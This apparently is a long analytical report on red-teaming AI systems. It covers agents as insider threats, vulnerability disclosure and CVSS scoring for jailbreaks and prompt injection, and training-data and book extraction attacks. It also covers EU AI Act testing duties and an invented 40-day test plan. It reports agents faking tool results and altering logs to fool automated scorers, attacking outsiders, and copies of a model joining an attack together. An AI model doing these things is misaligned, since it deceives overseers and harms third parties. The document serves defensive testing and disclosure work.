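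So a test measures how a model behaves in the situation it believes it is in. An attack on a company the model believes is fictional is only weak evidence that it would attack one it believes is real. Good behaviour in an obvious test is equally weak evidence of good behaviour in real use. Evaluators can run the same task in realistic and plainly artificial settings and compare the results. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Even then, it may be unclear what the model believed. AISI still could not tell when its agents had understood that their actions were real.

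The records of a test can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. In about 7% of transcripts, agents faked some of their tools' results, though only in small trials. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer and were not thinking about human readers. Security engineers already keep copies of logs where an intruder cannot reach them, and this precaution works just as well against an agent.

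The methods for catching malware and cars that cheat on emissions tests are harder to apply to AI models. An analyst can find the line of code that malware uses to check for a virtual machine, but a model has no such line. Testing in realistic conditions is also riskier. A diesel car on a test drive emits some extra exhaust, whereas an agent on the open internet may attack outsiders, as AISI discovered. AISI is now building finer controls on network access, which it hopes will keep its exercises realistic without exposing outsiders.

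### The agent as an insider

Sinha and colleagues argue that misbehaving agents are not entirely new to security, because they resemble insider threats. They concede that existing threat models do not account for the software itself becoming the adversary, as it does when an agent acts against its developers' intentions. In 2025 they also wrote that such systems seemed to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, but the break-ins of 2026 have made that assessment outdated.

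Insider-threat modelling deals with people who already have legitimate access to an organisation's systems and premises. The organisation limits what each employee can reach, requires two people for sensitive actions, keeps logs and withdraws access quickly when something looks wrong. The model covers malicious employees and also conscientious ones who break a rule to meet a deadline. The conscientious rule-breaker is probably the best human comparison for these agents, which were still trying to pass their tests.

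The comparison is a good guide to limiting damage, and it leads to much the same design as treating the model as an untrusted component. The maintainer who refused the malicious code acted as the second person in a two-person rule. In its technical report, OpenAI likewise recommends several independent controls for each security goal and says that restricted permissions, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

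Some controls on insiders, however, rely on facts about people. Employers check references, and employees know that they can lose their jobs or go to prison. It is unclear what would similarly deter an agent. The two-person rule also assumes that two employees are unlikely to go wrong together. When the attack on Hugging Face accelerated, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. A law firm that has one copy of a model approve payments proposed by another copy may get no more protection than if one employee signed twice.

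Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced some of those transcripts, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. A second copy of a model has some value as a check on the first, since some agents on the message board refused to join the attack and others objected to particular tactics. But a different model, or a person, is less likely to share the first copy's faults.

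Insider-threat modelling also assumes that someone breaks a rule. A chatbot that answers a bereaved user badly has not exceeded its permissions, and neither has one that writes a persuasive sales call for a customer who turns out to be a scammer. The method therefore has little to offer in either case.

Evaluators can test repeatedly whether an AI agent will misuse its access, which an employer can't practically do with an employee. They can run copies of the agent through the same scenario a thousand times, then change the instructions, the difficulty of the task or the chance of getting caught. This lets them estimate how often the agent oversteps and what makes it do so, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the test passes for real use.

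## Reporting and repairing what a test finds

A tester who extracts a contract from the email assistant has to tell someone who can stop it from happening again. Software security has an established procedure for this, which starts with a private report and normally ends with a patch. AI evaluators have borrowed parts of it, but many of their findings don't have an affected version to list or a patch to wait for.

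### From a discovery to a patch

Suppose the tester finds a new flaw in FFmpeg that lets a malicious video file read data from the server. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the tester reports it privately to FFmpeg's maintainers, who reproduce it and start repairing it. If they don't answer, or if the flaw affects many companies' products, the tester can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The two sides agree on a date for publishing the flaw, often 90 days after the first report. This gives the maintainers time to fix it and a reason not to delay.

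An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers assigns one to the flaw. The public CVE entry lists the affected versions, and companies use it to find out what to update. It usually also gives a CWE number for the general class of mistake, such as CWE-918 for server-side request forgery, and programmers use the CWE entry to learn what to avoid.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but the older version 3.1 has a simpler formula. For a flaw that affects only the component under attack, it adds two numbers and rounds up to one decimal place:

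- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The first four factors describe where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take some action. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. If any outsider can easily read confidential data through the FFmpeg flaw but cannot change or block anything, exploitability is 3.9, impact is 3.6 and the score is 7.5, which counts as high.

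The maintainers then release a corrected version and publish the details. The developer of the email assistant installs the new version, and the tester sends the same file again. If nothing comes back, the finding is closed. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to track, prioritise and mitigate their findings in much the same way, and to verify that a fix causes no new problems. That last check is important for a model because training it not to threaten tenants could also make it refuse to write a lawful eviction notice.

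### Three findings that fit badly

Three findings from an AI test show where the procedure fails. The first is a jailbreak that gets several companies' models to give instructions for a crime. The second is a hidden instruction that makes the email assistant send a contract to a stranger. The third is a bias that makes the assistant write harsher letters to tenants with foreign-sounding names.

| Step | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Biased letters |
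|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | Every developer whose model it works on, some unknown to the finder | The model's developer, the assistant's developer and the law firm could each reduce the risk | The same three, though none may have a team for it |
| What is affected | Hosted models that can change without notice | One combination of model, system prompt and tools | The same combination, for certain kinds of letter |
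| Severity | Depends on what the instructions add to a web search | Depends on what the tools can reach | Depends on a judgement about fairness |
| Repair | Retraining or a filter lowers the success rate | Restricting the tools can stop the theft, but the model can still be fooled | Retraining, once someone has decided what a fair letter is |
| Retest | Many attempts, with new wordings | One direct test of the tools, many of the model | Many pairs of letters that differ only in the name |

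Two people can use the CVSS formula and still disagree about how severe an attack is. Suppose the injection works once in 500 attempts and exposes the same confidential data as the FFmpeg flaw. CVSS rates an attack's complexity (AC) as high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Someone who counts the model's random choice of tokens as such a condition will lower AC from 0.77 to 0.44, which reduces the score from 7.5 to 5.9, a medium rating, while someone who thinks sending 500 emails is easy will leave the score at 7.5. The biased letters score zero because they don't affect confidentiality (C), integrity (I) or availability (A): they leak nothing, alter no records and block no service. Yet a tenant could lose a home because of one.

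Publication is also harder to time without a patch. The maintainers of FFmpeg can release the repair and the details together, so users can protect themselves as soon as criminals can read about the flaw. If a jailbreak still works after 90 days, publishing it helps criminals, but keeping it secret leaves customers unaware of a risk they could have planned for. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to papers on jailbreaks had been muted and mixed. Some researchers had told companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic what they found, but the weaknesses mostly remained and the models mostly stayed in use.

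### Treating an unpatchable weakness as a class

Sinha and colleagues want to extend the existing system by treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. Prompt injection would be a class that remains unresolved indefinitely. The email assistant's ability to send contracts to strangers through calendar invitations would be a vulnerability in that class, with an owner who can fix it. They also expect unpatchable flaws to need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties, especially when anyone can download the model.

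The catalogues already work partly this way. In November 2024 MITRE added CWE-1427, which covers software that fails to separate untrusted input from the instructions it gives an LLM. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw that let prompt injection leak information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The entry and the fix cover that particular way of getting data out, and Copilot can presumably still be fooled by other hidden instructions.

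The idea of assigning CVE numbers to AI flaws predates the current chatbots. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center published a note warning that a family of machine-learning classifiers was vulnerable to deliberate misclassification. The warning concerned a technique, so no single vendor could issue a patch. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, discussed what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper from Stanford, also proposed applying the security profession's disclosure policies to AI, partly because many organisations that adopt AI are unaware of its weaknesses.

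Allen Householder and other coordinators at the institute have since published lessons from handling AI disclosures (2024). Sinha and colleagues cite that paper for the point that a vulnerability in a complex AI system is more likely to come from how the model and other software depend on each other than from the model alone. If so, a report sent only to the model's developer will often miss someone who could help. Security coordinators have met this problem before, when one flaw affected many vendors. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for disclosures that involve several parties.

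The proposal works best when an attack has consequences in a particular product. What counts as an instance is much less clear for a model on its own. If every wording of a jailbreak counts as a specific implementation, the catalogue could fill with thousands of entries that differ by a few words, and developers would learn little about one entry from fixing another. If the instance is a model's exposure to jailbreaks in general, developers might never be able to close the entry. The biased letters have no natural place in the catalogues unless these start to cover failures that don't involve security.

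### Separate channels for flaws

Other researchers want new reporting channels for AI. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, describes the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc and says algorithmic flaws present distinct challenges. It takes CVD as a model but extends it beyond security. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others as an argument for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities.

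The main advantage of a dedicated channel is that it can accept the report about the biased letters. Its staff could include people who can judge a statistical claim about a model's behaviour, which a security department may not have. The main disadvantage is that responsibility is divided between two offices. The contract leaked through a calendar invitation because the model followed a stranger's instructions and a tool had too few restrictions, so the tester might have to report the leak twice, and each office could decide that the other should deal with it.

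Either system would need legal protection for testers, because a tester who risks a lawsuit or a closed account has good reason to keep quiet. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that hackers and software companies took decades to build a productive relationship, including protection from prison for people who report what they find. They want similar protection, called a *safe harbour*, for independent testing of LLMs, even when the company has no reporting programme. Longpre and others had called for a safe harbour earlier in 2024.

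### Flaw reports at DEF CON

McGregor and colleagues describe a trial of Cattell and colleagues' framework at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, a year after the White House's prompting contest. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 set aside for prizes. Many of those describing the trial also helped run it, and it had no comparison group, so their account is better evidence of what went wrong than of how well the framework works.

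The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope. A report had to show that the problem was important, back it with evidence and explain how it contradicted OLMo's documentation. Nobody can show that a model violates a purpose its developer never stated, so the organisers wrote new documentation with deliberately ambitious claims. This solved part of the severity problem, because the panel could compare the model's behaviour with a written claim. However, a developer can reduce the number of behaviours that count as flaws by claiming less in the documentation.

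The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they showed only one success with a known kind of attack. One success would have been enough in ordinary software, but the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. During the first day, it began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect the $50, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped awarding it for jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when jailbreaks stopped earning the $50 prizes that had kept him going. He then learned to gather broader evidence and won $2,350 in total.

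Some reports turned out to be about the software around OLMo. A separate filter, WildGuard, was supposed to stop harmful requests and replies. When it flagged something, the system prompted OLMo to refuse instead of sending a fixed refusal, so users could still persuade OLMo to answer. This setting was more permissive than the panel had expected, and participants couldn't see it, so they might have mistaken a weakness in the configuration for one in the model.

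The most conventional-looking repair was a change to the documentation. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel added a statement that the model was not meant for this. McGregor and colleagues link the case to two incidents in which lawyers gave courts citations that a chatbot had made up. They say the change makes such harm much less likely among responsible users, but they did not measure this. A law firm that reads the documentation can choose another model, but the model itself has not changed, so a tenant who asks OLMo about an eviction will get the same advice as before.

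They think it is probably best to combine a list of permitted uses, like the ones safety engineers work from, with bans on uses that turn out to be unsafe. The list would make the scope clearer, but it is an awkward fit for a product that developers advertise as good for almost anything.

### What companies pay for and what gets a number

Companies have drawn a similar line between single failures and systematic ones in their own bounties. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they are not discrete bugs that developers can fix directly. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. Winning these prizes takes much more than one bad reply, and a company can use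 the winning attack to test its next filter even if it cannot remove the underlying weakness.

The vulnerability databases that Ma and colleagues studied in 2026 still list flaws in software and rarely cover what a model writes. A buyer who finds no entries for a product therefore learns something about its software but very little about how it might write to a tenant.

### The word "poem", repeated for ever

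Sinha and colleagues' main example of poor coordination is an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to repeat a word such as "poem" for ever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then began producing other text, some of it memorised. To confirm the memorisation, the researchers searched nine terabytes of public text for passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched the model's output. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200.

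The researchers treated the discovery as a software vulnerability. They found it on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. But other people had independently found the same trick by early August, and at least one had posted about it without realising that the output was training data. According to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI waited until the paper came out to make the attack less likely to work and forbid it in its terms of use. The new terms might deter honest testers but wouldn't stop anyone trying to steal data.

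The repair was also narrow. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, OpenAI fixed one instance of the problem but not the whole class. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a later version of the study, report that the original attack no longer works but that models still drift away from their task in this way. They also found a second attack, which uses OpenAI's service for customising models to undo the chatbot training. They think this attack would be harder to patch without significant changes to the service.

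The evidence that Google later released models with the same weakness is weaker than Sinha and colleagues suggest. Gemini 1.5 Pro strayed from the task in 44% of 3,750 replies, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those replies matched known training data, and the matches came from 23 documents. Nasr and colleagues say only that Gemini leaks training data in rare cases.

A lack of information is also unlikely to explain the leak. Six of the ten researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and Google released Gemini after the attack was public. So neither an extended CVE system nor a separate AI centre would have prevented the leak just by passing on a warning. In 2023 the researchers had found no other commercial model on which the attack worked, so they could have warned Google only about a class of weakness, not a flaw in one of its products.

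A class entry might have helped if it came with a test for developers to run before release. The test would have to be large. If each of the 23 documents appeared in a different reply, about 0.6% of replies leaked something, and a test with 100 replies would miss the problem 54% of the time. Sinha and colleagues' proposal offers an obvious place to publish such a test, but a separate centre could publish it just as well. Either way, the test would have no effect unless Google ran it and was willing to delay a release over the result.

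A more recent case involved four companies. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got models to continue well-known books from their opening lines. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of their attempts with other books produced far less.

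It is hard to say how severe this is, and a security score cannot settle it, because the harm depends partly on copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues cite two American judgments that training a model can be fair use, within limits, and a German ruling, now under appeal, that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended, and the researchers published their findings. By then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. Its removal ended the problem for people who had been using it there, but did not show whether its successors had the same weakness.

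## What each classification changes in a test plan

A company planning a test first has to know what the law requires it to test. Legislators seldom say whether they regard AI as a kind of software, but they must specify what each duty applies to. The European Union's AI Act contains some duties that apply to models and others that apply to systems, and these lead to different tests.

### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

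Article 15 of the Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that filters job applications. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses in the system and change what it does or how well it works. Where appropriate, providers must also address weaknesses specific to AI, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The duty therefore applies to the system but includes attacks on the model, which is close to the merged practice Sinha and colleagues want.

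Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not name a test method. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, so trying each attack once would hardly be enough. Some failures also fit Article 15 poorly. A customer who jailbreaks an assistant through his own account is arguably not one of the "unauthorised third parties" the article covers, and it mentions biased outputs only where a system keeps learning from them.

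Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models powerful or widespread enough to cause harm across the EU. Their providers must conduct and document "adversarial testing of the model", as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market, using either their own testers or independent ones. It says the duties apply whether the provider offers the model alone or inside a product. Article 55 separately requires the same providers to ensure cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on.

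The two articles also apply from different dates. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, without changing the wording of Article 15. As of October 2026, the AI Act therefore requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models but does not yet require the high-risk systems built on them to be secure.

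When the security duty does apply, many providers can meet it through ordinary product law. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for nearly all products that contain software, and its Article 12, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, applies from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. The European Commission's *Recital 77* says that the manufacturer's risk assessment should still consider risks to the AI system's own resilience. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements does not settle accuracy or robustness. EU law therefore treats AI security as a branch of software security, much as CISA would, and uses separate rules for how well the system works.

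*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles. A provider who wants to prepare early also lacks official guidance on which tests would be enough, because the technical standards are late. The 2026 regulation gives their lateness as one reason for the delay.

That regulation also created a duty that requires something very like a jailbreak test of a whole system. From 2 December 2026, a company may not sell an AI system that lacks adequate safeguards if producing child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Adequate safeguards have to take account of users who try to get round them. To check compliance, a tester has to attack the model and its filters together and see whether a successful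 attack can be repeated. Producing such material is normally a crime, but the regulation's preamble mentions red-teaming for this purpose as an example of legitimate activity that a defence in national law may cover.

The law firm's email assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so most of these duties would fall on the developer of its model, if on anyone. If a developer sold the assistant for sorting job applications, it would be high-risk, and its developer and the model's supplier would need a written agreement on the information, technical access and help required for compliance. This would help testers, who often cannot find out which version of a hosted model they are attacking.

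### Controls, guides and audits

NIST's two main projects in this area differ in focus. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, proposed in August 2025, focuses on the system and follows CISA's classification almost exactly. It adapts the catalogue of security controls that US agencies already use for other computer systems to cases such as a single agent or several agents working together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the kind of AI, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Most of its categories concern the model or its training data, though it also covers instructions hidden in material that a system retrieves.

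OWASP's guides include both conventional security testing and model evaluation. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into evaluating the model, testing the safeguards and prompts around it, testing the infrastructure, and watching how the system behaves in use. The *AI Testing Guide*, published later the same year, has separate tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. A tester who followed either guide would need skills in both fields. But the guides are voluntary, and a customer with a small budget can order only one part.

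Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor normally checks whether a company has done what it promised or what a rule requires, so the promise or rule determines what the auditor examines. If a developer's safety plan covers only its model, an auditor could confirm that the developer fully followed the plan even if no one had examined the products built on the model.

### Forty days and six faults

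The effect of these choices is easier to see in a single case. The following example is invented, including all its numbers. Before a test of the email assistant, someone plants six faults in it:

- The program that opens attachments is an outdated version with a published flaw.
- The assistant can read every mailbox in the firm, although it needs only its user's.
- A tool that previews links will fetch any web address, so data can leave the firm as part of an address.
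- Instructions hidden in an email take effect in 2% of attempts.
- When a user says he no longer wants to live, the assistant replies badly in 10% of conversations.
- Summaries leave out the sender's main request in 12% of emails signed with foreign-sounding names, but in 6% of identical emails signed with English-sounding ones.

Three teams each get 40 person-days, or four people for two working weeks. The conventional team uses methods such as penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and configuration testing, much like the CISA services that Spring and Bawa describe for systems already in use. The model team gets the model and the assistant's system prompt. It can paste in emails but has no mailbox or tools. The merged team includes people from both professions and tests the whole assistant.

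| Work | Conventional team | Model team | Merged team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and rules of engagement | 4 days | 3 days | 5 days |
| Scanning and attachments | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Permissions, tools and ways out | 19 | 0 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| Conversations with distressed users | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Comparisons between groups | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Report | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Suppose the conventional team has time for 20 attempts at the injection, the merged team for 100 and the model team for 200. If the injection succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 33% in 20 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰), 87% in 100 and 98% in 200.

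The model team also holds 60 conversations as a distressed user, and the merged team holds 30. If the assistant fails 10% of the time, the model team has an almost 100% chance of seeing at least one bad reply, and the merged team has a 96% chance. To compare the summaries, the model team uses 400 emails, each in two versions that differ only in the name, and the merged team uses 200. One bad summary doesn't show that the assistant treats the two groups differently, because it sometimes leaves out requests from both. The teams need to find a statistically significant difference, and at the usual 5% level the model team has about an 85% chance of doing so and the merged team about 56%.

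| | Conventional team | Model team | Merged team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated attachment software | Finds | Misses | Finds |
| Access to every mailbox | Finds | Misses | Finds |
| Link tool that lets data out | Finds | Misses | Finds |
| 2% prompt injection | Only by chance (33%) | Finds (98%) | Probably finds (87%) |
| Bad replies to distressed users | Misses | Finds (almost 100%) | Finds (96%) |
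| Unequal summaries | Misses | Probably finds (85%) | Roughly even chance (56%) |
| Release decision | Release after three software repairs | Hold until the replies and summaries improve, then release with the software faults still present | Repair the software, add a fixed reply for users in distress, and release without summaries of tenants' emails until more tests are done |

The conventional team's decision protects the firm well against contract theft. Its testers don't need a successful injection, because they can call the assistant's tools directly, find that the link tool can leak a contract, and have the developer close that route. But the firm would also start using an assistant that treats tenants unequally and responds badly to a junior lawyer in a crisis, and neither problem would appear in the test report.

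The model team would expect about four successful injections in 200 attempts. With no tools to attack, it could not tell the firm that each success might expose every mailbox, and a manager could read "2%" as a small risk. The team would also use its delay to make the wrong repair for this fault. Retraining might lower the rate to 1%, while narrowing one permission and restricting one tool would prevent this theft altogether.

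Only the merged team can find all six faults, but its chance of doing so is only about 46%, assuming that its chances of finding each fault are independent. It spreads the same 40 days over more work, which weakens the comparison between groups most. To account for this, the team treats an inconclusive result as a reason to keep a feature switched off, which a company eager to launch might not accept.

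### What drives the result

The choice of planted faults affects the totals more than anything else. Three of the six are in ordinary software, so a team that examines ordinary software can be expected to find those three. If the faults had been one old library and five kinds of bad reply, the model team would have looked far better. The totals therefore don't show which profession is more useful in general. A firm should weight the faults by the harm they could cause, which depends on what the assistant does. For example, an assistant that handles a merger worth billions has a different worst failure from one that answers letters from evicted tenants.

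The teams in the example also do only their own kind of testing, though real teams don't have to. A good penetration tester would probably mention a callous reply from the assistant, and a good AI evaluator might ask what the model can access. The example is closer to a customer buying a standard service from a specialist under a contract that defines the scope.

The number of attempts per day is also an assumption, and automation can change it. Once the merged team has built a test mailbox and a script that checks whether a contract has been sent out, another 100 injection attempts might take a night of computing and no working days. That would raise the team's chance of finding the injection from 87% to 98%. Automation helps less with the distressed users. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges unreliable in medicine, so a clinician has to read those conversations. Automation may help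 with the summaries if people first check that an AI judge makes equally few mistakes on both sets of names.

The 2% figure assumes that the testers have found the right kind of attack. Suppose their wording works only 0.2% of the time, while a scammer has found one that works 2% of the time. The model team would then have a 33% chance of seeing a success in 200 attempts, about the same as the conventional team would have in 20 attempts with the scammer's wording. Testers should therefore spend some of the days set aside for prompt injection looking for new attacks, even though this leaves fewer days for repeating known ones.

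The merged team's figures also leave out the time its members need to agree on a threat model, explain their tools to each other and decide what counts as serious. If this required five extra days and the leader cut them from the comparisons between groups, the team would never learn about the unequal summaries. Two separate teams with 20 days each would avoid some of these meetings, but someone would have to notice that the model team's injection and the security team's link tool form a single attack.

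### A bare model, and a model anyone can download

If the developer sells only the model, through an online interface, the test no longer covers three of the faults, because the attachment software, the mailbox permission and the link tool belong to the customers' products. The conventional team would still check whether one customer can read another's conversations, whether stolen account keys can be cancelled, and how the provider stores its logs. Of the remaining planted faults, it might find the injection by chance but would miss the rest. The model team's results would be nearly the same as before, but they would now be most of what anyone could learn about these faults before sale.

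A sensible merged plan might give 8 days to the provider's service, 24 to the model and 8 to a trial assistant with a mailbox and tools. The trial assistant would show customers what a 2% injection success rate can lead to, though not in their own products. The provider can release the model in stages, publish the rate, warn customers to limit the tools, watch for abuse, and replace the model later if it has to.

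A developer who publishes an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, gives up most of those options. Users can remove the filters, write their own system prompt and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Nobody counts their failed attempts or closes their accounts, so a low success rate gives very little protection against someone willing to keep trying. Since the developer cannot repair the copies after release, the tests beforehand should include versions without filters and versions the testers have retrained, to see how easily someone could undo the refusals. The conventional part of the plan covers only the model files, the code that loads them and the signature that shows where they came from.

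This kind of release would not include the fixed reply for users in distress, because that reply is part of the assistant, not the model. The developer would have to train the model to respond better or warn builders clearly that it responds badly.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, only in exceptional cases. This spares a small firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents from a very expensive test. It also leaves a gap in EU law, because a retrained copy may reach users without any adversarial testing, even though the retraining may have weakened its refusals. If someone builds the model into a high-risk system, the duty to agree in writing on information and technical access covers suppliers of open-source general-purpose models, though it exempts suppliers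 of other open-source components. It is hard to see how a developer could make such an agreement with thousands of strangers who download its model.

### Who should lead

The leader's main power is to decide what to drop when time runs short. A security manager will probably protect the days for permissions and tools, because a stolen contract does obvious damage and it is clear who is to blame. A head of AI evaluation will probably protect the model tests. CISA's classification suggests that the security manager should lead. That manager already has a budget, a procedure for reporting flaws and the authority to stop a release, advantages that a new department would need years to acquire.

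Failures that involve no attacker risk being passed over whenever the team debates how to spend its time. Before work starts, a firm can reduce this risk by reserving days for these failures. In the merged plan, the leader could not reassign the 10 days for distressed users and comparisons between groups, whatever the scan found. This seems a better safeguard than choosing a leader with the right background, because the reservation would stay in the test contract even if the leader changed.

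Who leads the testing also affects how far outsiders can trust the result. In a July 2024 memo for the next US administration, MITRE recommended that independent parties test high-risk AI systems before the government buys them. MITRE does this kind of work for the government, so it has an interest in the recommendation. But independence would help in the invented case too. The assistant's developer has a reason to call an inconclusive comparison between groups a pass, while an outside team has less to lose by reporting that it was inconclusive. The outside team will also know less about how the assistant works, so it will spend some of its 40 days finding out.

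### Which skills to hire

The merged team's 40 days could come from two security testers (20 days), AI evaluators (14 days) and outside experts (6 days). At least one evaluator should know enough statistics to work out before the test how many attempts it needs. This is the skill that conventional teams are most likely to lack. In the example, testing only 50 pairs of emails would take less than two days and would probably miss the unequal summaries, but the firm would think someone had checked for them.

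The experts need only a few days, but their work is hard to replace. A clinician would help write the distressed user's side of the conversations and judge the replies, and someone who knows discrimination law could say which differences between summaries matter. Few firms could employ such people as full-time testers, so the practical course is to arrange their help before the test begins.

Someone must also read what the agents did, step by step. A script that checks only whether a contract left the mailbox would count a run as safe if the assistant tried to send the contract but the network was down. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a write-up on how AI models can cheat on agent tests, and the AI-assisted tools its staff have built to search transcripts for cheating.

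### When to test again

A test result applies to the version that the testers attacked. For the attachment software, the firm can check the version number after every update. A new model may change the rate of successful injections, the replies to distressed users and the summaries, even if its makers meant to improve something else. It may also be both more capable and more exposed to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models and found that the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, but warned that this may make a model easier to jailbreak.

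The firm does not have to repeat the full 40 days for each change. What it needs to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the attachment software | Scan, and the old malicious file once |
| New tool or wider permission | Permission review and direct attacks on the tools |
| New system prompt or filter | Injection, distressed users and group comparisons |
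| New model | The same three, and a check that the tools still reject bad requests |

After trying to fix the injection vulnerability, the firm needs to run about 150 attacks without a success to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is below 2%. If it kept the scripts, emails and labels from the first test, most of this work can run overnight. The firm also needs some new attacks for the new model, because the model's developer may have trained it on the old ones.

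A provider may change a hosted model without telling anyone, so the firm should also run a small test every night. Suppose the test makes 20 injection attempts and raises an alarm if three or more succeed. If the success rate stayed at 2%, this would give a false alarm about once in 140 nights. If an update pushed the rate up to 20%, the alarm would go off on the first night 79% of the time. The test would be nearly useless for spotting a rise from 2% to 4%, which would take more than 1,100 attempts on each version to detect reliably.

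Repairs can cause new faults. Microsoft's team put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders working together continuously may achieve more than a single round of red-teaming. In its memo, MITRE also argues for recurring tests, and cautions that a tested and repaired system is only "safer" in the areas the testers investigated. A firm that only repeats its old tests will keep learning about the same few risks, so it should reserve some days in each round for faults nobody has looked for yet.

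The law gives weaker reasons to test again. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a high-risk system's life, but the 2026 regulation will exempt most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The provision does not specify whether replacing the model counts. A developer who sells a recruitment assistant in November 2027 and replaces its model the following spring would have good reason to argue that the design has not changed significantly, although the new model could affect every reply the assistant writes.
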